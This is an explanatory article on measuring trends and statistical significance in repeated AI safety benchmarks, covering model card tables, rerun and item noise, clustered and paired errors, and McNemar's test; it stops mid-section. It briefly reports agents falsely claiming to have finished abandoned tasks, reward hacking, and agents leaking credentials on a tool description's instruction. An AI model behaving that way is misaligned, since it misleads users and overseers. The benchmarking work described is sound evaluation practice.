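# Reporting trends and statistical significance on repeated AI safety benchmarks

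## What a repeated safety benchmark measures

A safety benchmark is a set of test cases used to measure how often an AI model does something it should not, such as explaining how to build a weapon or claiming to have finished a task that it abandoned. Developers run the same benchmarks on each new model and publish the change in scores since the previous model. Readers take these changes, which are often very small, as a sign that models are becoming safer or more dangerous.

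For example, the safety table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) compares the new AI model with its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, on five automated tests. A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model and its test results.

| Test | What it covers | Change against Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Text to text safety | Safety policies, text prompts | +0.10% (non-egregious) |
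| Multilingual safety | Safety policies, several languages | +0.11% (non-egregious) |
| Image to text safety | Safety policies, image prompts | -0.33% |
| Tone | Tone of the model's refusals | +0.02% |
| Unjustified refusals | Ability to answer borderline prompts safely | -0.08% |

In the card, Google DeepMind colours improvements green and regressions red, and writes in its summary that the new model "outperforms Gemini 3.0 Pro across both safety and tone". The card doesn't report the number of prompts or a range of uncertainty for any row. It also omits the scores themselves, so a reader cannot tell whether the +0.10% is a change from a violation rate of 1% or 20%.

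The plus and minus signs are hard to interpret. The card describes the figures as increases or decreases "in performance", which would make a plus an improvement. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the card for a later model in the series, has the same five rows and labels the three safety tests and the refusal test "Lower is better". The "non-egregious" notes beside the two plus signs suggest that this convention already held in February. If so, text and multilingual safety got slightly worse, and the claim of better safety rests on the image row.

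Google DeepMind writes in the card that it expects variation in its automated results and therefore reviews flagged content by hand. The reviewers found that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives (responses that the automated check wrongly counted as violations) or not egregious. The company also warns that it keeps refining the tests, so the figures are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

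The hand review is decent evidence that the new model has not started to produce dangerous material, but it gives much less support to the benchmark figures. If many of the flags are mistakes, a change of a tenth of a point may only reflect how often the automated check errs, and the card mentions no matching review of the older model's flags. The caveats also don't help a reader tell a large change from a small one, because the same wording appears in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), where the text safety figure changed by -10.4%.

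### From item to rate

In a safety benchmark, a tester gives the model a set of items, each of which is a prompt, scenario or task. A judge, which may be another model, a program or a person, decides whether each response breaks the safety policy. The violation rate is the share of responses that break it. A run is one pass through all the items.

The most familiar kind of benchmark tests refusals. *Fortress*, from Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations and training data, has a little over 1,000 prompts in which experts try to coax a model into helping with weapons of mass destruction, political violence or financial crime. A panel of language models grades the responses using a marking scheme specific to each prompt, and the grades produce an average risk score. Each harmful prompt also has a harmless counterpart, which Scale AI uses to compute a separate score for over-refusal, because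 a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. Google's row for unjustified refusals serves the same purpose, and a falling violation rate means little unless the reader also knows how unjustified refusals changed.

Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, an older refusal test, had 1,000 prompts and ranked models by their number of violations, so a change of 0.1 percentage points was only one response. Google DeepMind's +0.10% might represent one response or a hundred, and nobody outside the company can tell which without the item count.

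Agent tests follow the same chain with longer items. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In one test from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the item is a coding task with an obstacle the agent cannot get past, such as missing network access. The response is the agent's attempt and its report to the user, and the judge decides whether the report misrepresents what the agent did. OpenAI reports a deception rate of 0.17 for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, and 0.47 for its predecessor o3. The rate for gpt-5-thinking was lower on 10 of the 11 types of obstacle. A 30-point fall that appears across nearly every type of obstacle is much harder to attribute to chance than any change in the Gemini table.

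Long attempts cost more to run than single answers, so agent tests often have few items. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a test by the security company Gray Swan for reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. The test has 25 scenarios, each worth four percentage points. The lowest rate in the article is 0.8%, which is possible only if Gray Swan ran each scenario several times or gave partial marks. Repeating items is common practice. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, each model attempts each task 10 times unless otherwise stated. Ten attempts at one task provide much more information about that task than about tasks in general, so reports need to state both the number of items and the number of attempts.

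### Three kinds of repetition

Safety benchmarks are repeated most visibly across successive models, sometimes within weeks. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, shows that the company issued or updated the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July 2026, for 3.7 Flash on 13 August and for 3.8 Flash on 2 September. Each card's table of automated safety tests gives the change from the model's immediate predecessor. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that text safety worsened by 1.17 percentage points, and its summary describes the model as performing "similarly" to its predecessor. Three weeks later, the 3.8 Flash card reported that multilingual safety worsened by 5.4 points, and its summary says that performance outside English "regressed slightly". A series of small losses could add up to a large one without any single table showing it, and readers cannot safely add the losses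 together because the tests change between cards.

A developer or an outside group can also test one deployed model repeatedly, perhaps daily, to catch an unannounced change or a fault in the service. The model can change even though its name stays the same. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 card that its comparison figures for live models such as o3 come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the values it published at launch. Testers can reasonably expect a deployed model's scores to scatter around a flat line, but it is hard to tell scatter from a real change.

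Outsiders see least of the repeated testing that happens during training, when developers test saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3 Pro describes automated and human evaluations "carried out continuously throughout and after the model's training". This is good engineering, but it can inflate the published score. Suppose a developer tests twenty checkpoints and releases the one with the best safety score. Some of that score is probably luck, because the scores are noisy and choosing the best one favors checkpoints that did well by chance. If the developer ran the benchmark again on the released model, the score would tend to be somewhat worse.

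### What an observed change contains

Every published change is a sum, whichever kind of repetition produced it:

observed change = real change in the model + chance + selection of results + changes in the test

Readers want to know the real change. Chance also affects the scores, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time and because any list of prompts is a sample of the many that the test's designers could have written. Selection affects the reported scores when somebody chooses which checkpoint, run or category to report after seeing the results. The test itself changes when its owners replace prompts, rewrite the judge's instructions or alter the harness, which is the software and settings they use to run the model.

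The judge's effect on a benchmark score can be much larger than the score changes reported in a typical model card. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judge model with 12 differently worded sets of instructions, and the measured harmful-response rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

The sum is a simplification because its parts can interact. For example, a new judge may happen to be lenient towards the new model's writing style. The sum is still the right starting point, because a table like Google's gives only the total. To interpret any trend in safety scores, a reader needs enough information from the publisher to tell how much of the total comes from the model.

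### The statistical terms

Suppose a model breaks the policy on 5% of prompts and the benchmark has 1,000 prompts. (These figures are invented, since Google DeepMind publishes neither its rates nor its counts.) A run will contain 50 violations on average, but a particular run may well contain 44 or 57 by chance, even if the model hasn't changed.

The **standard error** is the typical size of this chance error. For a rate p measured on n independent items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. Roughly two runs in three fall within one standard error of the true rate, between 4.3% and 5.7%.

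The tester does not know the true rate, but can use the run to calculate a **confidence interval**, a range of plausible values for it. With 50 violations, the usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of 5.0%, from 3.6% to 6.4%. The 95% means that if many testers repeated the exercise and each built an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate.

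A second model commits 51 violations on the same test, a rate of 5.1%. If both models had the same underlying violation rate, their counts would still differ by at least one in about 96 of every 100 comparisons, so this gap is no evidence that the second model is worse. A difference is **statistically significant** when chance alone would rarely produce one at least as large, by convention in fewer than 5 of every 100 comparisons. With these numbers, that takes a gap of about 19 violations, or 1.9 percentage points. Statistical significance concerns only chance, so a significant difference can still be too small to matter or come entirely from a new judge.

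**Statistical power** is the probability that a test will detect a real change of a given size. Suppose the second model's true violation rate is 4%, down from 5% for the first, a reduction of a fifth. Two independent runs of 1,000 prompts would show a significant difference only about one time in five, so the tester would usually miss the improvement. Detecting a true change of 0.1 percentage points, the size of Google's text safety figure, would require a far larger benchmark.

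### Who acts on the numbers

Developers use safety scores to decide what to release. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro met the launch thresholds its expert teams had set for child safety. A model either meets a threshold or misses it, so chance matters most when the model's score is close to the threshold.

Developers also use the scores to decide what to fix. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-main, the faster version of GPT-5, scored lower than GPT-4o in several categories on a set of conversations that resemble real use. It attributes three of the declines, including the one for sexual content involving minors, to natural noise, and calls the declines for threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation statistically significant. OpenAI promises improvements in every category, but particularly in those two. Using a significance test to set priorities this way is reasonable,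 provided it had enough power to detect a real decline in the categories where OpenAI blamed noise.

Governments also follow the trends. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced systems and published its trends report partly to help policymakers understand the pace of development. Companies choosing a model to build on are another audience. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter told reporters that anyone who hosts an openly available model will want to know that it behaves reasonably by default. The statistics may hardly matter for that decision, because the reward-hacking rates that iAfrica lists vary so widely, from 0.8% to 62.8%.

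Press reports tend to cover smaller gaps in firmer language. Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*, on the news site Futurism, described a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which GPT-5 gave harmful content in 63 of 120 responses and GPT-4o in 52. The article called the downgrade black and white. On the coin model, two equally safe systems would differ by at least that much about 15 times in 100, so the difference is not significant by the usual standard. It is still some evidence that GPT-5 is worse, and Landymore lists specific requests that GPT-4o refused and GPT-5 fulfilled, including one for a fictional suicide note. OpenAI objected that the group had tested GPT-5 through the developer interface, without the extra safeguards of ChatGPT, and that the company had since updated the model.

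## Why scores move when the model has not changed

The standard error formula used so far, √(p(1 − p)/n), treats each response as the toss of a weighted coin. It gives a sound estimate of the total uncertainty for one run of independent items, but it doesn't separate variation in the model's answers from variation due to the designers' choice of prompts, and the two need different remedies.

When a tester reruns an unchanged model on the same items, the score can change only because the model's answers vary. The choice of items also matters when readers use the score to estimate how the model would behave on prompts outside the test. Readers tend to treat published safety scores both as results on the test items and as estimates for other prompts, so it helps to know how much variation comes from the answers and how much from the choice of items.

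### Rerun noise and item noise

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the split. For each item, let x be the model's expected score, meaning the average it would get if the tester asked the same question a very large number of times. Let σ² be the variance of those repeated answers. If the n items are independent, the variance of the benchmark score is

Var(mean) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

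Here Var(x) measures how much the expected score differs from item to item, and E[σ²] is the answer variance averaged over the items. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. The E[σ²] part is rerun noise and the Var(x) part is item noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise, respectively.

Suppose a safety benchmark has 400 items. The model never breaks the policy on 380 of them, and it breaks the policy half the time on the other 20. Its long-run violation rate is 10 in 400, or 2.5%. In each run, the 20 unstable items behave like coin tosses, so the number of violations is usually close to 10 but not exactly 10. About 95% of reruns produce between 6 and 14 violations, or a rate of 1.5% to 3.5%.

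If a developer ran this test twice on the same model, the two violation rates would differ by at least half a point almost two-thirds of the time. In about a third of cases, the second rate would be lower by at least that much, and the developer could truthfully report a fall of roughly a fifth.

For these 400 items, E[σ²] is 0.0125 and Var(x) is 0.0119, so the two kinds of noise are almost equal here, though this is not true in general. The next table shows three ways to get a rate of 2.5%, with standard errors in percentage points.

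| How the 2.5% arises | Rerun noise | Item noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items always fail, 390 never do | 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 20 items fail half the time, 380 never do | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| All 400 items fail one time in 40 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

The squares of the parts add up to the square of the total, which is why 0.56 and 0.54 make 0.78. The total is the same in every row and equals the value from the coin formula. But a tester who reran the benchmark every day would get the same score each time in the top row, and scores that vary from day to day in the bottom row. The tester can't distinguish these cases from a single run, because it gives only one answer per item.

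### What repeated answers can remove

The obvious remedy is to ask each item K times and average the answers, which Miller calls resampling. Rerun noise shrinks and item noise stays where it was:

Var(mean) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

In the 400-item example, going from one answer per item to ten cuts the rerun standard error from 0.56 to 0.18 points. The total standard error falls only from 0.78 to 0.57, and no number of repeats will bring it below 0.54. Miller advises raising K, the number of answers per item, until E[σ²]/K is small compared with Var(x), and then stopping. In his example, where the items' expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per item cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half and six by five ninths. Resampling could never remove more than two thirds of it.

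Adding new items reduces both kinds of noise, so if the number of responses is fixed, new items are better than repeats for supporting a claim about prompts in general. But good items take a lot of work to write, while repeats need only computing time. Repeats also make it possible to estimate how much of the noise is of each kind. If an item fails in a fraction f of its K answers, then f(1 − f) × K/(K − 1) estimates its σ², and the average over items estimates E[σ²].

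Ten answers to each of 400 items make 4,000 answers, and a tester who treats them all as independent gets a standard error of 0.25 points. That would be right for 4,000 different items. For 400 items asked ten times each, the standard error for a claim that extends beyond those items is 0.57 points, more than twice as large. To calculate it, the tester should average the answers to each item and then compute the standard error across the 400 averages.

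Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature to reduce noise. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of each token, or word fragment. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token, and most of the scatter between reruns disappears. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At zero temperature, each chance becomes 0 or 1. This removes the rerun noise but triples the item variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run was already 1/4 (1/12 from items plus 1/6 from reruns), so it stays the same, and the tester can no longer reduce it by averaging reruns.

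Setting the temperature to zero can also bias the score. Suppose a model gives the unsafe answer 30% of the time on 40 of 400 single-token items and never on the rest, so its violation rate is 3%. At zero temperature it would always give the safe answer and score 0%, but users at the ordinary temperature would still see violations. Wang adds that low temperatures and fixed random seeds are brittle because they keep the answers fixed only for exactly the same model. A new version with almost identical behavior can switch a borderline item from always safe to always unsafe.

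Miller does endorse one way of removing rerun noise completely. When a multiple-choice question asks for the answer in the first token, the tester can score the item from the probabilities the model assigns to the options. Most of the safety tests described so far need a judge to assess a whole response or a whole attempt at a task, so their testers have to rely on resampling.

### Items that come in groups

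All of this assumes independent items, but many benchmarks contain families of related items. Reading tests include several questions about one passage, and multilingual tests often use one set of prompts translated into many languages. A model that fails one item in a family is more likely to fail the others, so a second item from the same family provides less new information than an unrelated item would.

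The clustered standard error, which Miller borrows from the social sciences, corrects for this:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different items i and j in the same family, where s is an item's score and s̄ is the mean score. If items in a family tend to fail together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If they always have the same score, the formula treats each family as one item. If their scores are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the correction has almost no effect.

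Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models on three capability tests:

| Test | Items | Families | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

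Precision depends on the square of the ratio, so DROP's 9,622 questions measure the score about as precisely as 1,030 independent ones would. The ratios range from 1.10 to 3.05 even though DROP and RACE-H both ask questions about passages, so nobody can guess the correction from a test's format.

These ratios do not apply to safety tests, but safety tests can have the same structure. A test that translates one list of harmful requests into ten languages is built like MGSM, and so is a test that wraps many requests in the same jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. If a developer reports the number of prompts but not the number of families of related prompts, readers cannot judge how precise the score is.

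Repeated answers to the same item are also related, and some safety researchers treat them as a group. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) tested models on the bias test BBQ and the safety test SafetyBench, repeating the same prompts several times under different conditions. Its statistical model gives each prompt its own baseline, so that repeated answers to one prompt are not treated as independent observations.

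### How large rerun noise is in practice

The best-documented example from safety testing is *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 212 coding tasks, each with a hidden or open risk, such as a tool description that tells the agent to send it secret credentials. Programs check afterwards whether the harm occurred, so no judge model adds noise. The team ran 11 models under up to five harnesses and repeated every combination four times. The share of attempts that caused harm varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of 0.40 to 1.22 percentage points, depending on the model. Each of those figures pools between 622 and 1,013 combinations of task and harness, so results from smaller tests should vary more.

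We can check the decomposition against the detailed counts. Claude Opus 4.8 had 769 usable combinations. It caused no harm in any of the four attempts on 574 of them, caused harm in all four on 103, and had mixed results on the remaining 92. All of the measured rerun noise comes from the mixed combinations. With these counts, the formula gives a rerun standard error of 0.65 points, compared with the observed 0.64.

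Item noise in Opus 4.8's score is about 1.3 points, twice the scatter between its four repetitions, even if the 769 combinations are treated as independent. They are not independent, because they come from at most 212 tasks tried under four harnesses, and a clustered calculation would probably give a larger figure. A reader who took the scatter between repetitions as the full uncertainty would therefore be badly overconfident. Feng and colleagues warn that their standard deviations are not confidence intervals for the headline rate.

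That headline rate also depends on the number of attempts, because the team counts a task as compromised if any of the four attempts causes harm. Across all models, the average rate is 46.0% with one attempt, 51.0% with two, 53.4% with three and 55.0% with four. Counting the worst of several attempts is reasonable for safety, where even one leaked password is unacceptable. But adding attempts raises the expected rate under this rule, whereas averaging over them would leave it unchanged. A developer who moved from one attempt to four under this rule would report a rise of nine percentage points with no change in any model.

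Short benchmarks are much less steady. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of coding assistants that measures quality, not safety. It has 16 scenarios, each played with a neutral and a rude simulated user, for a total of 32 items. The team ran one unchanged setup, based on the model GLM-5.1, five times. It passed the automated checks in all five runs on 15 items, failed them in all five on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. Those 16 items are half of the test, although the paper describes them as a small set.

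Even so, the overall quality index barely moved, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. The index averages the pass rate with five steadier scores from a judge model. The counts above imply that the pass rate alone has a rerun standard error of about 6 points for a single run. A steady aggregate can therefore include a component that is far too noisy to report by itself.

The noise is larger still with only eight scenarios. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) presents SimpleAudit, a tool for organizations that need to compare models in a language without a safety benchmark. In each scenario, an auditor model holds a conversation with the target model, and a judge grades the result on a five-level severity scale, which the tool converts to a score from 0 to 100. In a set of eight Norwegian scenarios, a one-level change in one scenario moves the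 score by 3.1 points. The auditor writes new messages each time, so scores vary between reruns because of the auditor and the judge as well as the target.

Gautam and colleagues ran every setup ten times and measured how far the average of fewer runs typically was from the ten-run average. For models with their safety training intact, the gap was 8.3 points for a single run and 0.9 points for nine. Scores settled faster for models from which the team had removed the tendency to refuse, with a gap below 2 points from three runs onwards. The team concludes that ten runs are enough, because scores settle to within about a point and they want to detect differences of 5 to 20 points between models.

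The single-run figure is a useful warning, but the conclusion is too strong. The average of nine runs will always be close to the average of the ten they were drawn from. If the runs are independent, this overlap alone would shrink a gap of 8.3 points to about 0.9. It is more important to know how far a ten-run average is from the score the model would get over a very large number of runs. A single-run gap of 8.3 points implies that this distance is typically nearly 3 points, and that two fresh ten-run averages of the same model would differ by almost 4 points on average. Noise of that size could explain a 5-point difference between models, but not a 20-point difference.

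In the V3AST-Bench figures for Opus 4.8, item noise was larger than rerun noise. But Wang analyzed millions of answers to individual questions, mostly on capability tests, and found that rerun noise is usually larger when a tester compares two models item by item. On the maths test MATH500, item noise was typically less than half of rerun noise. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same saved model.

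The findings are compatible because two models tend to struggle with the same items. The difficulty of the items therefore largely cancels out of the difference between their scores, while each model's inconsistency between runs does not. As a result, rerun noise can be a modest part of the uncertainty in a score but most of the uncertainty in a change in that score. Repeating the items helps a developer who publishes trends more than one who publishes a single rating.

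### What the error bar is for

Researchers disagree about whether a score on a fixed set of items needs an error bar. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents that operate a phone for a user. In their main analysis, they recorded whether each agent's next action was safe, unsafe or useless at 684 risky moments from real phone sessions. They call the resulting percentages "exact corpus-level measurements on fixed evaluation sets" and give no error bars for individual models.

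If the claim concerns only those 684 moments, there is no item noise to report, because nobody sampled any items. But there is still rerun noise. Each agent's counts add up to 684, so each percentage rests on one answer per moment, and an agent with any randomness in its answers would get a somewhat different percentage on a second pass. The percentages are exact for that pass, but they are still estimates of how the agent behaves, even on the same 684 moments.

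Most of the paper's conclusions hold despite the objection because they rest on very large differences. When MobileAgent 3.5 took a relevant action, it chose the safe one 31.4% of the time, compared with 88.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Tang and colleagues also rank Claude first on this measure, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.7%. The 2.3-point gap is about one standard error if one treats the two sets of results as independent samples, so it is weak evidence about which agent would do better on other screens.

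Wang disagrees. He thinks measuring rerun noise alone is appropriate only when the specific questions are what matter, as in a driving theory test with published questions or a list of famous open problems. Most tests use their questions to measure an ability, so the error bar has to account for the choice of questions. Miller likewise treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population.

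The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader set of similar questions. The distinction appears in *New Report*, NIST's summary of its February 2026 publication AI 800-3. NIST asks evaluators to say which one they mean but does not tell them which to use. It notes that evaluators often want to make claims about generalized accuracy.

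NIST evaluated 22 language models on three capability benchmarks and compared several ways of computing confidence intervals. The ordinary standard error, the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on questions of the same kind as the benchmark's. It gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, because it includes variation between items that doesn't add uncertainty when the questions are fixed. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

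Applied to the 400-item safety example, the distinction leads to these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Claim | Standard error | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model broke the policy 10 times in this run" | None, since this is a count | – | – |
| "The model's violation rate on these 400 items is 2.5%" | √(E[σ²]/(nK)) | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| "The model's violation rate on prompts like these is 2.5%" | √((Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n) | 0.78 | 0.57 |

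If the items come in families, the broader claim needs a standard error clustered by family and computed on the item averages. Because the families are part of the fixed test, the narrower claim doesn't need clustering, provided that the answers to different items are independent.

NIST also recommends a more complex method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of every item together with the ability of every model. In NIST's tests it produced narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, the models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of simple table questions and a set of logical fallacy questions. They answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but their performance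 varied more between table questions. If the two sets had the same number of questions, a rerun would therefore change the fallacies score more.

The broader claim has a weakness that no formula can fix, because safety prompts are not drawn at random from all possible prompts. Experts write them, and designers keep the ones that work. Feng and colleagues, for example, tried out their tasks on a small model and looked for ones on which it caused harm. Miller himself describes the larger population as hypothetical. The wider standard error estimates only how much the score might have differed if similar designers had produced another set of prompts in the same way. It does not cover the difference between such prompts and what real users or attackers type.

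That is a reason to treat the wider interval as a minimum, not to drop it. The narrower interval suits a developer who only wants to know whether 50 known jailbreaks still work after a patch. A claim that a new model is safer than the last one covers much more than the items on the test, so it should come with the wider interval.

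## Testing whether a difference between two scores is real

A published trend consists of comparisons between scores, and each comparison has a standard error of its own. Suppose an old model and a new model each answer the same 1,000 prompts once. The old model breaks the policy on 30 prompts and the new one on 42, and 12 prompts appear on both lists. These invented results fit into four cells:

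| | New model violates | New model complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model violates | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Old model complies | 30 | 940 | 970 |
| Total | 42 | 958 | 1,000 |

The violation rate has risen from 3.0% to 4.2%. A developer could accurately call this a rise of 1.2 percentage points or a 40% increase, but neither description helps a reader decide whether the new model is really worse.

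### Two separate scores

The simplest test treats the two rates as independent measurements. Miller gives the standard error of the difference between them as

SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The standard error is 0.54 points for the old model's rate and 0.63 for the new model's, so the standard error of the difference is 0.83. Dividing the 1.2-point rise by 0.83 gives a z-score of 1.44, which is the number of standard errors between the observed difference and zero. The rise is not significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96.

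The p-value for this difference, the probability that two models with equal true rates would have scores at least this far apart, is about 0.15. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from -0.4 to +2.8 points.

This unpaired test is appropriate when the models answered different prompts, for example two random samples from a large pool. Outsiders also have to use it when a developer publishes rates and prompt counts but no per-prompt results. When both models answered the same prompts, the test usually overstates the uncertainty, because some prompts are harder than others for both models and the formula doesn't account for this.

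### Comparing the models item by item

The paired test starts from the difference on each prompt. Let d be 1 if only the new model violates the policy, -1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they behave alike. In the example d is 1 on 30 prompts, -1 on 18 and 0 on the other 952. Its mean is 0.012, which is the same 1.2-point rise as before. The standard error is

SE(paired) = √(Var(d)/n)

With these counts, Var(d) is 0.048 and the standard error is 0.69 points, down from 0.83. The z-score rises to 1.73 and the p-value falls to 0.08. The 95% interval is now about -0.2 to +2.6 points, so the data are compatible both with no change and with a violation rate that has nearly doubled.

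Miller also gives a version that uses the correlation ρ between the two models' item scores:

SE(paired)² = SE_A² + SE_B² - 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B

When the two standard errors are about equal, pairing reduces the variance by roughly the fraction ρ. Here ρ is 0.31, so pairing has about the same effect as adding 450 prompts. (In Miller's worked example, ρ is 0.5 and he reports a reduction of one third, but his formula gives one half.) Miller recommends that developers publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation whenever they compare models. They already have the item results needed to calculate all three.

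Wang found a rule of thumb for readers who can't calculate the paired variance of the difference. On many tests, it is close to the variance of a single model's score, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5, so the standard error of one score can serve as a rough standard error for the change. In the example this gives 0.59 points, less than the true 0.69. The rule will make changes look more certain than they are if two models' rare safety failures are less correlated than their mistakes on the capability tests Wang mostly studied.

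Pairing doesn't remove the noise from rerunning a model, so it works best combined with averaging over repeated answers. Wang calculated how far apart two models with about 50% accuracy must score on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, for a p-value below 0.05. The difference must be 11 points in an unpaired test without averaging, 8 points with either pairing or averaging alone, and between 2 and 4 points with both.

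He saw the same effect when he compared two related training runs on SWE-bench Verified. The unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. The paired analysis gave a z-score of 1.7 with one answer per problem and 3.5 after he averaged the answers over five consecutive checkpoints.

If the items come in families, the paired standard error needs clustering too. Miller's formula adds up the differences within each family c before squaring them:

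SE(paired, clustered) = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_{i in c} (dᵢ - d̄) )² )

The correction could be large in the example. If the 30 prompts on which only the new model failed were three requests, each written in ten languages, the evidence for a rise would come from only three requests, and the z-score of 1.73 would be far too high.

### McNemar's test for yes-or-no results

When each model has one yes-or-no result per item, a simpler paired test uses only the items on which the models disagree. Here, that leaves 48 prompts. The 940 prompts on which neither model failed and the 12 on which both failed provide no evidence about which model is worse. If the models had equal violation rates, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way.

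McNemar's test calculates how often 48 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 18. The probability of 30 or more heads is 5.6%, and counting 30 or more tails as well gives a p-value of 0.11. The split would have had to reach 32 to 16 to be significant at the 5% level. The exact version of the test is the same calculation as the sign test, which Wang used to check his own method.

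The test also has a large-sample version, which divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. This gives 12/√48, or 1.73, matching the paired z-score. Its p-value of 0.08 is lower than the exact 0.11 because the exact test is conservative when counts are small. Either test is acceptable, but running both and reporting the lower p-value slightly overstates the evidence. The exact version is the safer default, especially with fewer than about 25 disagreements.

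The p-value depends heavily on how many violations the models share. In the next table, the totals stay at 30 and 42 and only the overlap changes.

| Violations in common | Only the new model | Only the old model | Paired SE (points) | Exact McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 30 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 30 | 18 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 17 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 12 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.0005 |

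Every row would produce the same two headline figures. In the top row, the models fail on entirely different prompts, and the rise could easily be due to chance. In the bottom row, the new model fails on every prompt the old model failed on, plus 12 more, which would almost never happen by chance. A developer can resolve the ambiguity by also publishing the count of shared violations.

McNemar's test does not work when item scores are fractions or averages over several answers. In those cases the tester should compute the difference between the two models' average scores on each item and use the paired z-score. Like the other tests, McNemar's test assumes that items are independent.

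### Why overlapping intervals are not the test

Overlapping error bars are not a reliable sign that a difference is insignificant, although many readers conclude from them that nothing has changed. In the example, the 95% intervals are 1.9% to 4.1% for the old model and 3.0% to 5.4% for the new one. They overlap and the difference isn't significant, so the check gives the right answer in this case.

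If the new model had committed 50 violations, its interval would be 3.6% to 6.4%, which would still overlap the old model's. But even the unpaired test would give a z-score of 2.29 and a p-value of 0.02, so the rise would be significant.

Checking whether two 95% intervals overlap is too strict a test for a difference. The intervals are separate only if the gap between the scores exceeds 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), but the difference is significant once the gap exceeds 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is always smaller. When the standard errors are equal, the first threshold is 41% larger, and two models with the same true rate would have separate intervals in only about 6 of every 1,000 comparisons, instead of the 50 that the 5% standard allows. Someone who relies on overlap will therefore miss many real changes, and even more when the models share items, because intervals computed separately for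 each model don't account for the pairing.

Some readers make the opposite mistake and check whether one model's score falls inside the other's interval. In the original example, the new model's 4.2% is outside the old model's interval, which suggests a real rise, but the old model's 3.0% is just inside the new model's interval, which suggests no change. With equal standard errors, this check would falsely flag a difference in about 17 of every 100 comparisons between models with the same true rate.

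Wang applies the point to Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models, which gives unpaired intervals of around 7 points either side of the score on HumanEval. Two of those models would have to differ by √2 × 7, or about 10 points, for an unpaired test to show a significant difference, and many of the differences in the report are smaller than that. He adds that no single error bar per model can be right for every comparison, because the difference in scores is less noisy between two similar models than between two very different ones. For a trend, the relevant error bar is the one on the change in score.

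### A handful of long runs

Agent tests may give only ten yes-or-no results per model, and there is no natural way to pair one model's attempts with the other's. Fisher's exact test suits small, unpaired samples like these.

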